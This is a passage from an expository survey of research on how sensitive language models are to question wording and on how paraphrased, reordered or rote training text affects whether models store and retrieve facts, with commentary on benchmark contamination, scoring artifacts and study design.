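Each additional point means the average deviation is half as large. On general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.19, a deviation of 22 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score at 3.43, or about 9 points. Choi left out the questions on which Llama was consistent, so neither figure describes ordinary questions, and the comparison exaggerates Llama's disadvantage. The score also doesn't measure correctness. On mathematics, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B, 2.73 against 1.92, although it answered only 34 percent of the questions correctly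 and Llama answered 74 percent.

In a much smaller study, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (October 2025), Navarro Carranza tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 600 science questions from the ARC benchmark and one paraphrase of each. Accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower on the paraphrased questions. Navarro Carranza checked paraphrases by hand and found that some added or omitted information, and also mentions errors that seem to come from the required answer format. The study does not include a retest.

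In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed those that seemed to change the meaning. The strongest models were from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generation of early 2025. The table shows GPT-4.1's results in percent.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy across wordings | Questions with more than one result |
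|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3 | 37.4 | 29.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3 | 73.7 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 94.0 | 89.7 | 15.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4 | 90.5 | 7.7 |

Accuracy changed by less than 5 points on each benchmark, but the results for many individual questions depended on the wording. Faghih and colleagues call the small changes in accuracy an illusion of stability. In their most extreme example, a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 16.9 percent on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and when they took each question's most common result across wordings, but those two results differed for 23 percent of the questions.

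That figure can mislead, because on the two factual benchmarks a result can be right, wrong or "not attempted". On SimpleQA, the same small model was right about 1 percent of the time, but its result changed for 22 percent of the questions. Nearly all of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. The wording affected whether the model guessed, which matters to a user but is weak evidence of what the model knows.

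### Newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two leading commercial models from 2025 and several open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks in *Brittlebench*. They used three kinds of paraphrase and recorded the largest drop in score among them. Averaged over the benchmarks, this drop was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5. The open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, lost at most 1.2 points. Romanou and colleagues had set GPT-5 to do as little reasoning as possible. Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models were more consistent when they reasoned at length before answering, so GPT-5 might also do better with its normal settings.

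Typos and spacing errors lowered scores more than paraphrases did, by up to 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. This fits the robot experiment in which a controller trained on paraphrases remained sensitive only to typos and odd capitalization. Romanou and colleagues also point out that a language model may make a question easier when rewording it, by replacing unusual phrasing with standard phrasing.

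Romanou and colleagues found less stable rankings than Lunardi and colleagues did. A single kind of change altered the order of the models in 63 percent of cases. The two results are compatible because Romanou and colleagues included typos and stray characters as well as paraphrases, and because they counted any change of order, which is a much stricter measure than Lunardi and colleagues' correlation across 34 models of very different ability. Benchmark scores can therefore distinguish a strong model from a weak one despite changes in wording, but they can't always distinguish between two strong models.

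*PersistBench* (2026), a test of how often assistants misuse what they remember about a user, includes a small check of rewording on newer models. On 50 samples, rewording changed how often the models brought memories into unrelated topics from 36 to 34 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68 to 76 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The second change is only four samples. These totals suggest that the failures do not depend on exact phrasing, but individual samples could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

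### The argument from a paraphrase gap to memorization

Lunardi and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated scores on the older benchmarks, and Navarro Carranza treats the drop on ARC as a possible sign of memorization. The argument behind this has four premises:

1. The paraphrase means the same as the original question and is no harder.
2. The scoring method recognizes a right answer equally well for both.
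3. The drop is larger than run-to-run variation would produce.
4. The best explanation of the remaining drop is that the model saw the original question during training.

All four have to hold for the conclusion to follow, and the published studies give reasons to doubt each of them.

### Faulty paraphrases

Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations and to complete any sentence fragment naturally. The second instruction is risky for HellaSwag, one of their six benchmarks, in which a model reads an unfinished passage and chooses the best of four continuations. If GPT-4o mini finishes the passage, it has changed the question. Lunardi and colleagues argue that the paraphrases are sound because the first and fifth sets led to the same average accuracy, 54 percent, but two equally faulty sets would also have matched. They list manual checks as future work.

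Faghih and colleagues had people check their paraphrases. On GSM8K, the annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6 percent of the pairs. If most of these were bad paraphrases that the checks had passed, they could account for much of the drop in average accuracy on that benchmark, which was 3 to 6 points for every model.

Results from a stricter filter suggest that faulty paraphrases cause some of the apparent sensitivity of strong models to rewording. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share of questions on which the original wording and the majority of wordings led to different results fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percent. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent, while for the much weaker GPT-3.5 it stayed at about 12.7 percent. They conclude that their findings hold under the stricter filter, and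 the general pattern does. But a model that rarely makes mistakes of its own will fail mostly on bad questions, so faulty paraphrases probably account for a larger share of the apparent sensitivity in better models.

A paraphrase can also be harder than the original question even when it keeps the meaning, for instance because it is longer or uses rarer words. Asking people to answer both versions would be a good way to check this. If they also do worse on the paraphrases, the model's drop in score is weak evidence of memorization.

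### Scoring artifacts

Rewording a question can change the form of a model's answer without changing its content. Asked a multiple-choice question about the capital of France, a model might reply "B", "Paris" or "The answer is (B), Paris." A grading program that looks for a single letter may accept only the first. If the new wording leads the model to give longer answers, measured accuracy falls even though the answers are just as correct.

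*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring. Seven models answered the same questions inside 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. Under the usual automatic scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation was half a point and the average accuracy was 90 percent. On mathematics problems, scores from a carefully written program that recognized equivalent expressions were about as stable as those from the language-model judge.

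Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts may be more an artifact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their results support this for average accuracy but less clearly for individual answers. They had people grade answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks. For 73 percent of the questions, all 12 templates led to the same verdict, while for the other 27 percent at least one template led to a different verdict. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48 percent. Human graders are unlikely to mark an answer wrong because of its format, so better scoring does not eliminate these differences.

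The wording of the answers matters too. Multiple-choice questions are often scored by calculating the probability a model assigns to the text of each option and taking the most probable one as its answer. For *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it. With this method, the smallest English model scored 71.6 percent on an easy set of ARC questions and its Spanish counterpart scored 66.3. When the two models had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent. Apparently, the Spanish model had learned about as much but the wording of the right options was less familiar to it, although some facts may also have been lost in translation.

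Replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised the English models' accuracy on ARC by 8 to 14 points, and doing this only to the wrong options lowered it by 12 or 13. The solution that Janeiro and colleagues propose, ParaEval, treats all options alike. If $a_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$th wording of option $i$, the model's answer to question $q$ is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_i\;\max_j\;\log P\big(a_i^{(j)}\mid q\big).$$

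The method compares the answer options, each in its most favourable wording. This reduced the average difference between models trained on the same content from over 2 points to less than 1. The method is meant to test whether a model has learned something in at least one form, so it can't show whether the model can handle every form.

### Variation from run to run

A model's output can vary when the same prompt is repeated, even with randomness set close to zero, but many studies set the model to choose the most probable token every time and assume that this removes random variation. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded the instructions given to language models that grade other models' answers. They first ran identical instructions five times with randomness close to zero, and the grades were the same 89.8 percent of the time. A researcher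 who assumed that identical instructions always produce identical grades would have attributed the other 10 percent to wording.

Rewording had a much larger effect than that. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, agreement was 0.89 for identical instructions and averaged 0.40 for reworded ones. Human annotators given reworded instructions reached 0.80. But when Subasic and colleagues ran identical instructions with a more usual amount of randomness, agreement was only 0.39, about the same as for reworded instructions with almost no randomness.

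These figures are for grading instructions and may not carry over to benchmark questions, which often have one clear answer. They do show that the baseline can range from small to overwhelming, depending on the settings. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once and acknowledge that they can't separate random variation from the effect of wording. Using a language model as a judge raises the same problem, since the judge's own prompt could also have been worded differently.

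### Questions the model has seen and questions it has not

If a drop in accuracy remains after all this and memorization is the cause, the drop should be larger for questions that were probably in the training data. Lunardi and colleagues tested this by comparing benchmarks of different ages, since older questions have had more time to spread across the web. Fewer models lost accuracy on the newer benchmarks, but the correlation was only −0.33 and not statistically significant. With only six benchmarks, all published between 2017 and 2020, the comparison was unlikely to detect anything but a very strong effect.

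Faghih and colleagues raise a different objection, based on their finding that models often fail on the original question and succeed on a paraphrase. Memorizing the original can't explain that pattern. They reasonably conclude that some apparent signs of contamination may be sensitivity to wording, but changes in both directions don't rule out memorization. In the invented example, 50 answers got worse and 30 got better. Judging by the 30 improvements, other causes might account for about 30 of the declines, which leaves 20 unexplained.

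Models may do better with common wording, whether or not they have seen the question. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (*Lexical Popularity*, EACL 2026) tested this on four open models whose pretraining text is public. They replaced nouns and verbs in test questions with dictionary synonyms, most of them rarer. One of the two larger models, Pythia 6.9B, fell from 75 to 63 percent on a test of everyday physical reasoning and from 80 to 58 percent on questions about cause and effect. Scores on grammar tests fell less. The questions that models got wrong after the change contained word sequences that were less common in the pretraining text than those in the original versions.

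Ruzzetti and colleagues then measured how well the models had memorized the test questions, for example by checking whether a model could complete a question from its first half. These measures barely predicted which questions a model would answer correctly, so a model can depend heavily on familiar vocabulary without having memorized the test. The size of the drops in accuracy is less certain, because a dictionary synonym can be clumsy or have the wrong sense in context. A small language model classified about 95 percent of a sample of the reworded questions as having kept their meaning, but those questions may still read unnaturally.

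In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) compared models' performance on seen and unseen text. They gave models conclusions from medical abstracts and asked what kind of causal claim each one made. Six of the seven models had trained on the Pile, a large text collection that includes the older abstracts, and none could have seen the newer ones. For the models trained on the Pile, accuracy on older and newer sentences differed by less than 1.5 points. Accuracy on original sentences and on paraphrases was also nearly equal. In a second test, the models chose between an original sentence and its paraphrases as the answer to a question and showed no preference for the original.

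This is the right kind of comparison, but the models were too weak for it. The six models trained on the Pile answered between 17 and 25 percent of the four-choice questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. Rewording a question can't make a model less accurate if it is already guessing. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also point out that a model doesn't necessarily memorize a text in its training data, because it may need to see the text a hundred times or more before it can reliably reproduce it.

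### What a sound test needs

A better test would use models that do well on the task and compare the paraphrase gap on seen questions with the gap on new ones:

$$D=\big(A^{\text{seen}}_{\text{original}}-A^{\text{seen}}_{\text{paraphrase}}\big)-\big(A^{\text{new}}_{\text{original}}-A^{\text{new}}_{\text{paraphrase}}\big),$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. If a model loses 6 points on questions it has seen and 5 on questions it hasn't, memorization of the original wording has only 1 point left to explain. A general weakness with reworded text affects both gaps and so cancels out. The same is true of clumsy paraphrases and rigid scoring, provided that the researcher treats both sets in the same way. The new questions have to date from after the model's training data ends, and they should match the old ones in topic, style and difficulty. Otherwise $D$ may measure those differences instead.

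The difference between the two gaps has more random error than either gap alone, so a researcher would need a large number of questions. Each original question should be run as many times as it has paraphrases, with the same settings. People should check at least a sample of the paraphrases and scored answers. They should also write some of the paraphrases, since language models may smooth out the kind of phrasing that the model being tested finds difficult.

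A model with a $D$ of zero may still have encountered the test. If its training data contained reworded copies of the questions, it might do equally well on every wording. A model that ignores most of the question would also show no gap, so the test should include minimal edits that change the correct answer.

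## Learning a fact and being able to retrieve it

Unlike the tank problem, which contains all the numbers needed to solve it, many questions leave out information the model needs. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on descriptions of its equipment, one of which says "Tank 7 takes 15 minutes to empty." If a technician later asks how long tank 7 takes to empty without supplying the description, the assistant has to answer from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

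The assistant may be able to recite the sentence, completing "Tank 7 takes" with the words from training. It may have stored the fact, meaning that its weights link tank 7 to 15 minutes in a way that at least one kind of request or a direct inspection of the model can reveal. And it may be able to retrieve the fact from a kind of request in which it never saw that fact, such as a maintenance sheet entry that reads "Tank 7. Time to empty:".

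Let $A(f,r)$ be 1 if the model answers correctly when asked for fact $f$ in request form $r$, and 0 otherwise. Lucky guesses aside, a single form with $A(f,r)=1$ shows that the model has stored the fact, but a single form with $A(f,r)=0$ is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because the model may answer correctly when asked in another form. Several experiments with invented facts have tested whether paraphrases help models store facts, retrieve them, or neither.

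### A hundred thousand invented biographies

The best-known of these experiments is in Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They invented 100,000 people, so that a model could learn about them only from the training text. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. A program turned these facts into a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

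The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The training data included the biographies of the people in the test but no questions about them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

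| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly (percent) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41 |
| Five, in the same words but different orders | 70 |
| Five, in different words and different orders | 96.6 |

When trained on one biography of each person, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly but could rarely answer questions about them. More than half of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. A model more than five times larger, which saw each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

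Later papers often credit paraphrasing with the rise from 9.7 to 96.6 percent. But rewording alone brought the model to only 41 percent, and shuffling the unchanged sentences did more. The reason lies in what the model can use to predict each fact. In a biography with a fixed order, the part of the loss that concerns the employer is

$$-\log p(\text{employer}\mid\text{name, birth date, birth city, university, major}).$$

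The model can learn to predict a person's employer from their name, or from their birth date and birth city. The data allow 67,200 dates and 200 cities, or about 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so a date and a city together almost always identify one person. A model that relies on them recites the text well, but a question that contains only the name doesn't include the cues it needs. Rewording doesn't remove these cues, because the date and city still come first in every copy. Shuffling the facts does, since on average one copy in six mentions the employer before any other fact.

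Allen-Zhu and Li found direct evidence of this inside the model. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and uses it to predict the next token. They trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the hidden states at several points in a biography. For the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier was right about 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was right almost every time. For the model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, it was right almost every time from the start, before the text had mentioned any of the six facts. When the biographies were reworded but not reordered, accuracy at that early point was about 45 percent for the birth city but under 6 percent for the employer, which comes later in the biography.

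The model doesn't need to see every fact directly after the name. With five random orders, a given fact comes first at least once for only about 60 percent of the people ($1-(5/6)^5$), yet the model answered almost all the questions correctly. It seems to have learned a general way of storing facts about people. Allen-Zhu and Li also added a second group of 100,000 people with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on questions about the first group, who each still had the same single biography, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

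Training on questions about some facts also helped the model retrieve others. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the beginning, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography.

These models were tiny by current standards and were trained only on biographies and questions, so their failures are probably more extreme than those of a large model trained on the web, where facts about well-known people appear in many orders. The lesson applies best to facts that a developer has in only one document.

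Retrieving a fact also differs from using it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report in *Physics of Language Models* that models good at retrieving facts struggle with simple judgements about them, such as whether a stored number is even or odd.

### Identical copies can work as well

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found a result that seems to conflict with the result from the biographies. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into the training data. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. In one condition the passage was repeated verbatim, and in another it was paraphrased differently each time.

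The researchers then measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of three kinds of sentence: sentences taken word for word from the passage, paraphrases of those sentences, and sentences that required the model to combine several statements. Training on identical copies raised the probability more than training on paraphrases did for all three kinds, including the paraphrased ones. But the model also forgot the identical copies faster, and by the end of the experiment, at step 2,000, the two conditions were about equal.

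Chang and colleagues describe forgetting with the share $R$ of the initial gain that remains after $t$ further steps. It falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps:

$$R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx -a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

A larger $a$ means faster forgetting. For the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle of three pretraining stages, $a$ on the reworded sentences was 0.25 after training on identical copies and 0.23 after training on paraphrases. At the latest stage, it was 0.21 for both. Paraphrases therefore slowed forgetting only slightly, and not always. They more clearly reduced the gap between sentences from the passage and reworded ones, almost closing it.

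The two studies measure different abilities. Chang and colleagues tested whether models could complete reworded sentences, but did not test them with questions. Their result shows that training on identical copies can make a model store a fact at least as strongly as training on paraphrases, but provides little evidence about whether the model can retrieve the fact when prompted in another way.

### Paraphrases against textbooks and blogs

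Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tried to explain the conflict and asked whether paraphrases are the best use of extra training text. As an alternative, they propose auxiliary views, which are texts that explain the same knowledge in another genre and framing. A paraphrase of the sentence about tank 7 might be "Tank 7 is empty after a quarter of an hour", while an auxiliary view might be a chapter for new technicians that explains how long to wait before opening the tank and why. Some developers also write documents of this kind about the principles they want a model to follow.

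The researchers collected 36 documents that postdate OLMo 2's training data: 12 computer science papers, 12 opinions from US appeals courts and 12 medical case reports. GPT-4.1 paraphrased each document paragraph by paragraph. GPT-5-mini wrote textbook chapters, blog posts and answers in the style of Stack Exchange. The researchers then continued pretraining OLMo 2 for 100 steps, adding text about the documents at every step.

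They compared four mixtures: the original document repeated, the original with nine paraphrases, the same with auxiliary views added, and auxiliary views alone. All four contained the same number of tokens about the documents, so adding auxiliary views meant showing the original less often. The tests included 4,515 multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the documents and 322 about things a reader would have to infer. The table shows the results in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model in the run that followed OLMo 2's original pretraining most closely.

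| Training text | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Original document, repeated | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Original, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

Paraphrases added nothing measurable to plain repetition here. Auxiliary views helped, but even the best mixture scored only 8 points higher on stated facts than no training at all. With 322 questions, chance alone can easily move a score on inferences by 3 points, so the difference between repetition and paraphrases is too small to be meaningful. The 9-point difference between paraphrases and auxiliary views is hard to explain by chance.

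The model trained only on auxiliary views also shows that a model can be relatively good at answering questions about documents even if it is relatively poor at reciting them. Of the four trained models, it was the best at choosing the right answer, but it assigned the lowest probability to the documents' own phrases when the researchers gave it statements to complete.

To equalize the number of tokens, Lee and colleagues had to repeat the original and its paraphrases more often, which might have lowered the scores in those conditions. When they removed the extra repetition, in a different training set-up, the conditions ranked the same but the differences shrank. The model scored 38.9 percent on stated facts with paraphrases and 39.9 percent with auxiliary views only. On inferences, the scores were 41.5 and 46.5 percent.

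Other explanations for why the auxiliary views helped fit the evidence less well. Leaked test answers seem an unlikely cause, because the views contained the exact target phrases of only a third of the factual test items, compared with 60 percent for the paraphrases. The question-and-answer format of some views doesn't seem to be the cause either, since textbooks alone and blogs alone worked about as well as the Stack Exchange style. Nor does extra knowledge from the model that wrote the views. When the researchers had 11 configurations of different models write them, the writing model's knowledge of the subject did not predict how well the trained model did, and the best results came from the one with the least knowledge.

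The number of words a writer produced correlated with the trained model's accuracy at 0.68. But text volume can't explain the advantage over paraphrases, because the auxiliary views in the main experiment came to about 1.6 million tokens and the nine sets of paraphrases came to about 2 million.

Order may be part of the reason. GPT-4.1 worked paragraph by paragraph, so its paraphrases kept the order of the original, as did the reworded biographies with which Allen-Zhu and Li reached only 41 percent. A textbook chapter or a blog post presents the facts in a new order and next to different facts. Lee and colleagues did not test paraphrases with shuffled paragraphs, a comparison that would show how much of the benefit comes from order and how much from explanation.

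The model with 1 billion parameters gained little from auxiliary views, but the benefit grew with model size from 7 billion parameters to 32 billion, the largest tested. Adding auxiliary views to paraphrases also raised accuracy on stated facts by 1.2 to 3.3 points in five models from other families or generations, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters.

### Overfitting and batch size

Paraphrases did help in some of these experiments. During training, a model processes a group of texts, called a batch, before each adjustment of its weights. A document that the researchers insert at every step makes up a large share of a small batch but is diluted by general web text in a large one.

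With batches of 64 texts, Lee and colleagues found that repeating the original document improved the 7-billion-parameter model's performance on inferences for about 20 exposures. Performance then fell sharply because the model was overfitting, or fitting the exact text at the expense of everything else. When the original was rotated with nine paraphrases, performance improved until about 40 exposures, by which point the model had seen each wording only about four times. If overfitting depended only on exact repetition, the paraphrases should have delayed it much longer, so a paraphrase apparently acts as a partial repeat.

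Training on the repeated original became more stable as batches grew, and with 256 texts per batch it nearly matched training on paraphrases. On stated facts, paraphrases helped models with at least 7 billion parameters when batches were small, but with batches of 256 they were slightly worse than repetition for two of the models. They slightly hurt the 1-billion-parameter model on inferences even with small batches.

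Lee and colleagues use batch size to reconcile the earlier reports. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 texts of 512 tokens, about 49,000 tokens per step, and found a large benefit from paraphrasing. Chang and colleagues used 2,048 texts of 2,048 tokens, about 4.2 million per step, and found none. Allen-Zhu and Li's batches also contained only biographies, so no general text diluted the repetition.

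Batch size is probably part of the answer, but it can't be all of it. The experiment that varied it used only six documents, and the two earlier studies differ in many other ways, including the number of exposures and the kind of test. A bigger batch also wouldn't have solved the main problem with the single biographies, which is that the birth date and city come before the employer and identify the person. Paraphrases can slow overfitting, as diluting the text does, and those that change the order of the facts can also remove this misleading cue, which dilution leaves in place.

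Lee and colleagues also compared how far training moved the weights in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. Training on paraphrases moved them most. Adding auxiliary views reduced the movement, though it remained larger than with the repeated original. Compared with the repeated original, auxiliary views changed the middle and final layers more and a band of upper-middle layers less. The 1-billion-parameter model, which had gained little from auxiliary views, did not show this pattern.

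They think that when the model trains on paraphrases, much of the change in its weights comes from absorbing differences in wording, whereas auxiliary views let it form a more general representation with less change. The measurements fit this account but don't establish it. Training on the repeated original changed the weights least, yet the model did not learn best from it, so a small change does not by itself indicate good learning. Nobody has yet shown that the pattern of weight changes produced by auxiliary views causes better recall.

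### Learning the request form before the fact

If a model can't answer "Tank 7. Time to empty:", it may have stored the fact too weakly, or it may have stored it well but be unable to retrieve it in this form. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the fact and the form together, so it can't show which explanation is right. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two by training in two stages. They mostly used Pythia-410M and invented capitals of invented countries.

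In the first stage, one copy of the model learned 1,000 capitals in five request forms: a statement, a label followed by a colon, a question, a short dialogue and a command. Another copy learned the same capitals from the same number of tokens, but only as statements. In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new capitals from the same text, which contained only statements such as "The capital of X is Y." Any difference in how they retrieve the new capitals must therefore come from the first stage. The table shows the percentage of new capitals that each copy produced.

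| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |

Both copies had learned the capitals, but one could not produce any of them when the request looked like an item in a list. Its score on the list form stayed at zero even after four times as much training on the new capitals. The same contrast appeared for currencies, populations and founders of organizations, and more weakly for birth years.

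The successful transfer was fairly narrow. The list form was absent from training, but it differs from one of the five trained forms only by a hyphen at the start. The requests in the last two rows share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any trained form, and earlier practice with five forms helped only a little with them. The model seems to have learned to respond to particular endings rather than to requests for a capital in general.

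Other tests support the same conclusion. The copy trained only on statements failed on "- Capital of X:" but succeeded 94.8 percent of the time on "- Capital of X is". Across 16 request forms, accuracy rose from 2 percent when only the last token of the request matched the training sentence to 97 percent when the last four did. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request made almost no difference.

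In the first stage, the model could learn how to answer in a form even from false answers or facts about a different subject. Jang and colleagues repeated that stage with capitals assigned to the wrong countries and, separately, with currencies. Accuracy on the new capitals, averaged over the list form and the colon-ended statement, was 68.1 percent after the wrong capitals and 94.4 percent after the currencies, compared with 98.5 percent after correct capitals and 1.2 percent after statements only.

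Jang and colleagues wrote 5 percent of the target facts in the five request forms and tested the model on other facts, which it had seen only as statements. The model retrieved 38.1 percent of these other facts through the list form. When the same 5 percent appeared as paraphrased statements instead, it retrieved 0.3 percent. With 20 percent of the target facts in the five request forms, it retrieved 74.4 percent.

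In the tank example, the company could write ten paraphrases of every sentence, such as "Tank 7 is empty after 15 minutes", and the assistant might still leave the maintenance sheet blank or fill it in wrongly. With the same effort, it might do better to write entries such as "Tank 3. Time to empty: 22 minutes" for a small share of the tanks and leave the others as statements. If the assistant fails at first, it may still have learned about tank 7, so the company should prompt it in the form used in training before adding more copies of the fact.

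### The state just before the answer

Jang and colleagues then looked for what connects the request form to the stored fact. They examined the "context state", their name for the hidden state at the last token of the request, just before the model answers. In the copy trained only on statements, they ran the failing list request but replaced its context state in an early layer with the one from the successful statement form. Accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3 percent. Putting the list form's state into the successful statement form reduced accuracy from 99.7 to 2.3 percent. Neither inserting a random state of the same size nor replacing the state at the country's name restored any accuracy.

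Accuracy rose to 95.1 percent even when the replacement state came from a request about a different country, and to 94.6 percent when it came from a request about a currency. The state therefore can't be supplying the answer. It seems to let the model retrieve a fact it has already stored.

Most of the effect comes from a single direction, which is one fixed pattern of changes to the numbers in the hidden state. The researchers calculated this direction from the difference between requests ending in "is" and requests ending in a colon, with the word "value" in place of "capital" so that the direction contained nothing about capitals. Adding it to the hidden state raised accuracy on the list form from 0 to 92.1 percent.

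The effect depends on more than which word comes last, at least in the Pythia models. When the researchers replaced the state in a slightly later layer, a replacement state from a request about another country still restored 70 percent of the answers, while one from the words "The weather today is" restored only 2 percent.

In the last experiment, Jang and colleagues changed the model's hidden state during training instead of during the test. The model trained on the same statements as before, but at the point where it had to predict the capital, they shifted its state towards the one that another request form produces. They then tested the model without shifting its state. Accuracy on the colon-ended statement, a form they had not used to calculate the shifts, rose from 2.4 to 94.3 percent, compared with 10 percent after random shifts. This is good evidence for a causal account in which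 training attaches a fact to the state present at the time, and a request that produces a very different state fails to retrieve it.

All four models in the study are small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they differ widely in how well they retrieve facts after training on statements only. Pythia-1.4B retrieved 4 percent of the capitals through the list form, while Qwen2.5-1.5B retrieved 60 percent. Random shifts during learning also helped Qwen considerably. A large model trained on millions of lists, tables and forms has probably already learned many of the request forms that people use, so it may need little or no extra practice with them.

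### Facts learned by rote

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, give a reason to doubt that repeating the same words produces recitation and varying them produces understanding, an idea that paraphrase augmentation can seem to rest on. They had models memorize invented facts in a form with no natural language. To teach a model that Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother, they trained it on the two names with a meaningless symbol between them, using the same symbol for every mother in the set.

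After 20 passes over 100 such facts for each of five relations, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered ordinary requests correctly 36 percent of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it for one pass on half of the facts, using a single ordinary wording for each relation, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy rose to 76 percent on ten other wordings. Although the fine-tuning was in English, the model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. All eight models tested, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved in the same way.

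More rote learning led to better generalization. In a test with facts about authors, Wu and colleagues stopped the rote learning stage at different points and then gave the model 50 facts in one wording. The model answered 35 percent of requests in unfamiliar wordings correctly after 3 passes of rote learning, 89 percent after 6 and 98 percent after 10. After 20 passes, it reached 76 percent even when given only one fact in one wording, repeated eight times.

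Some of these figures come from lenient scoring, which counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in 50 tokens of output. In a similar run, the average probability of the right name in unfamiliar wordings was only 0.17 after the first pass of fine-tuning. The facts are also bare pairs of names, without the context of a real document.

Still, the result shows that exact repetition doesn't have to lock a fact into one wording. It also fits the biography experiments if we consider the text just before each fact. In the rote stage, only the other name and the symbol come before "Cody Ross", so the model has to link the two people directly. In the single biographies, other facts about the person come between the name and the fact being learned, and the model can use those instead. The repetition itself may matter less than which parts of the repeated text the model learns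 to rely on.

When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model directly on ordinary requests, a single wording worked much worse than the two-stage method. With ten paraphrased wordings, both methods reached about 90 percent, but the two-stage method needed half as many training tokens.

### Learning twenty facts in a row

A model that can retrieve a fact may lose that ability when it learns something else. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught twenty invented facts, one after another, to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The training data for each fact were either one statement repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples.

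Right after learning a fact from the repeated statement, a model could often state it but not use it. When asked whether a container made of Zorvathine would stay solid with liquid nitrogen inside, it might reply that the metal melts below −10 °C but not answer the question. O'Neill and colleagues graded answers leniently, for containing the fact, and strictly, for answering the question. The two grades differed by 26 to 28 points after repeated statements and by 3 to 4 points after varied examples.

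After training on all twenty facts, the 4-billion-parameter model correctly answered 1 percent of strictly graded questions about the first nineteen if it had learned from repeated statements, and 46 percent if it had learned from varied examples. A follow-up experiment varied the form of the data for an early fact independently of the form used for the ten facts after it. The model retained 8 or 9 percent when the later facts came as repeated statements, regardless of how it had learned the early fact, compared with 44 to 48 percent when the later facts came as varied examples.

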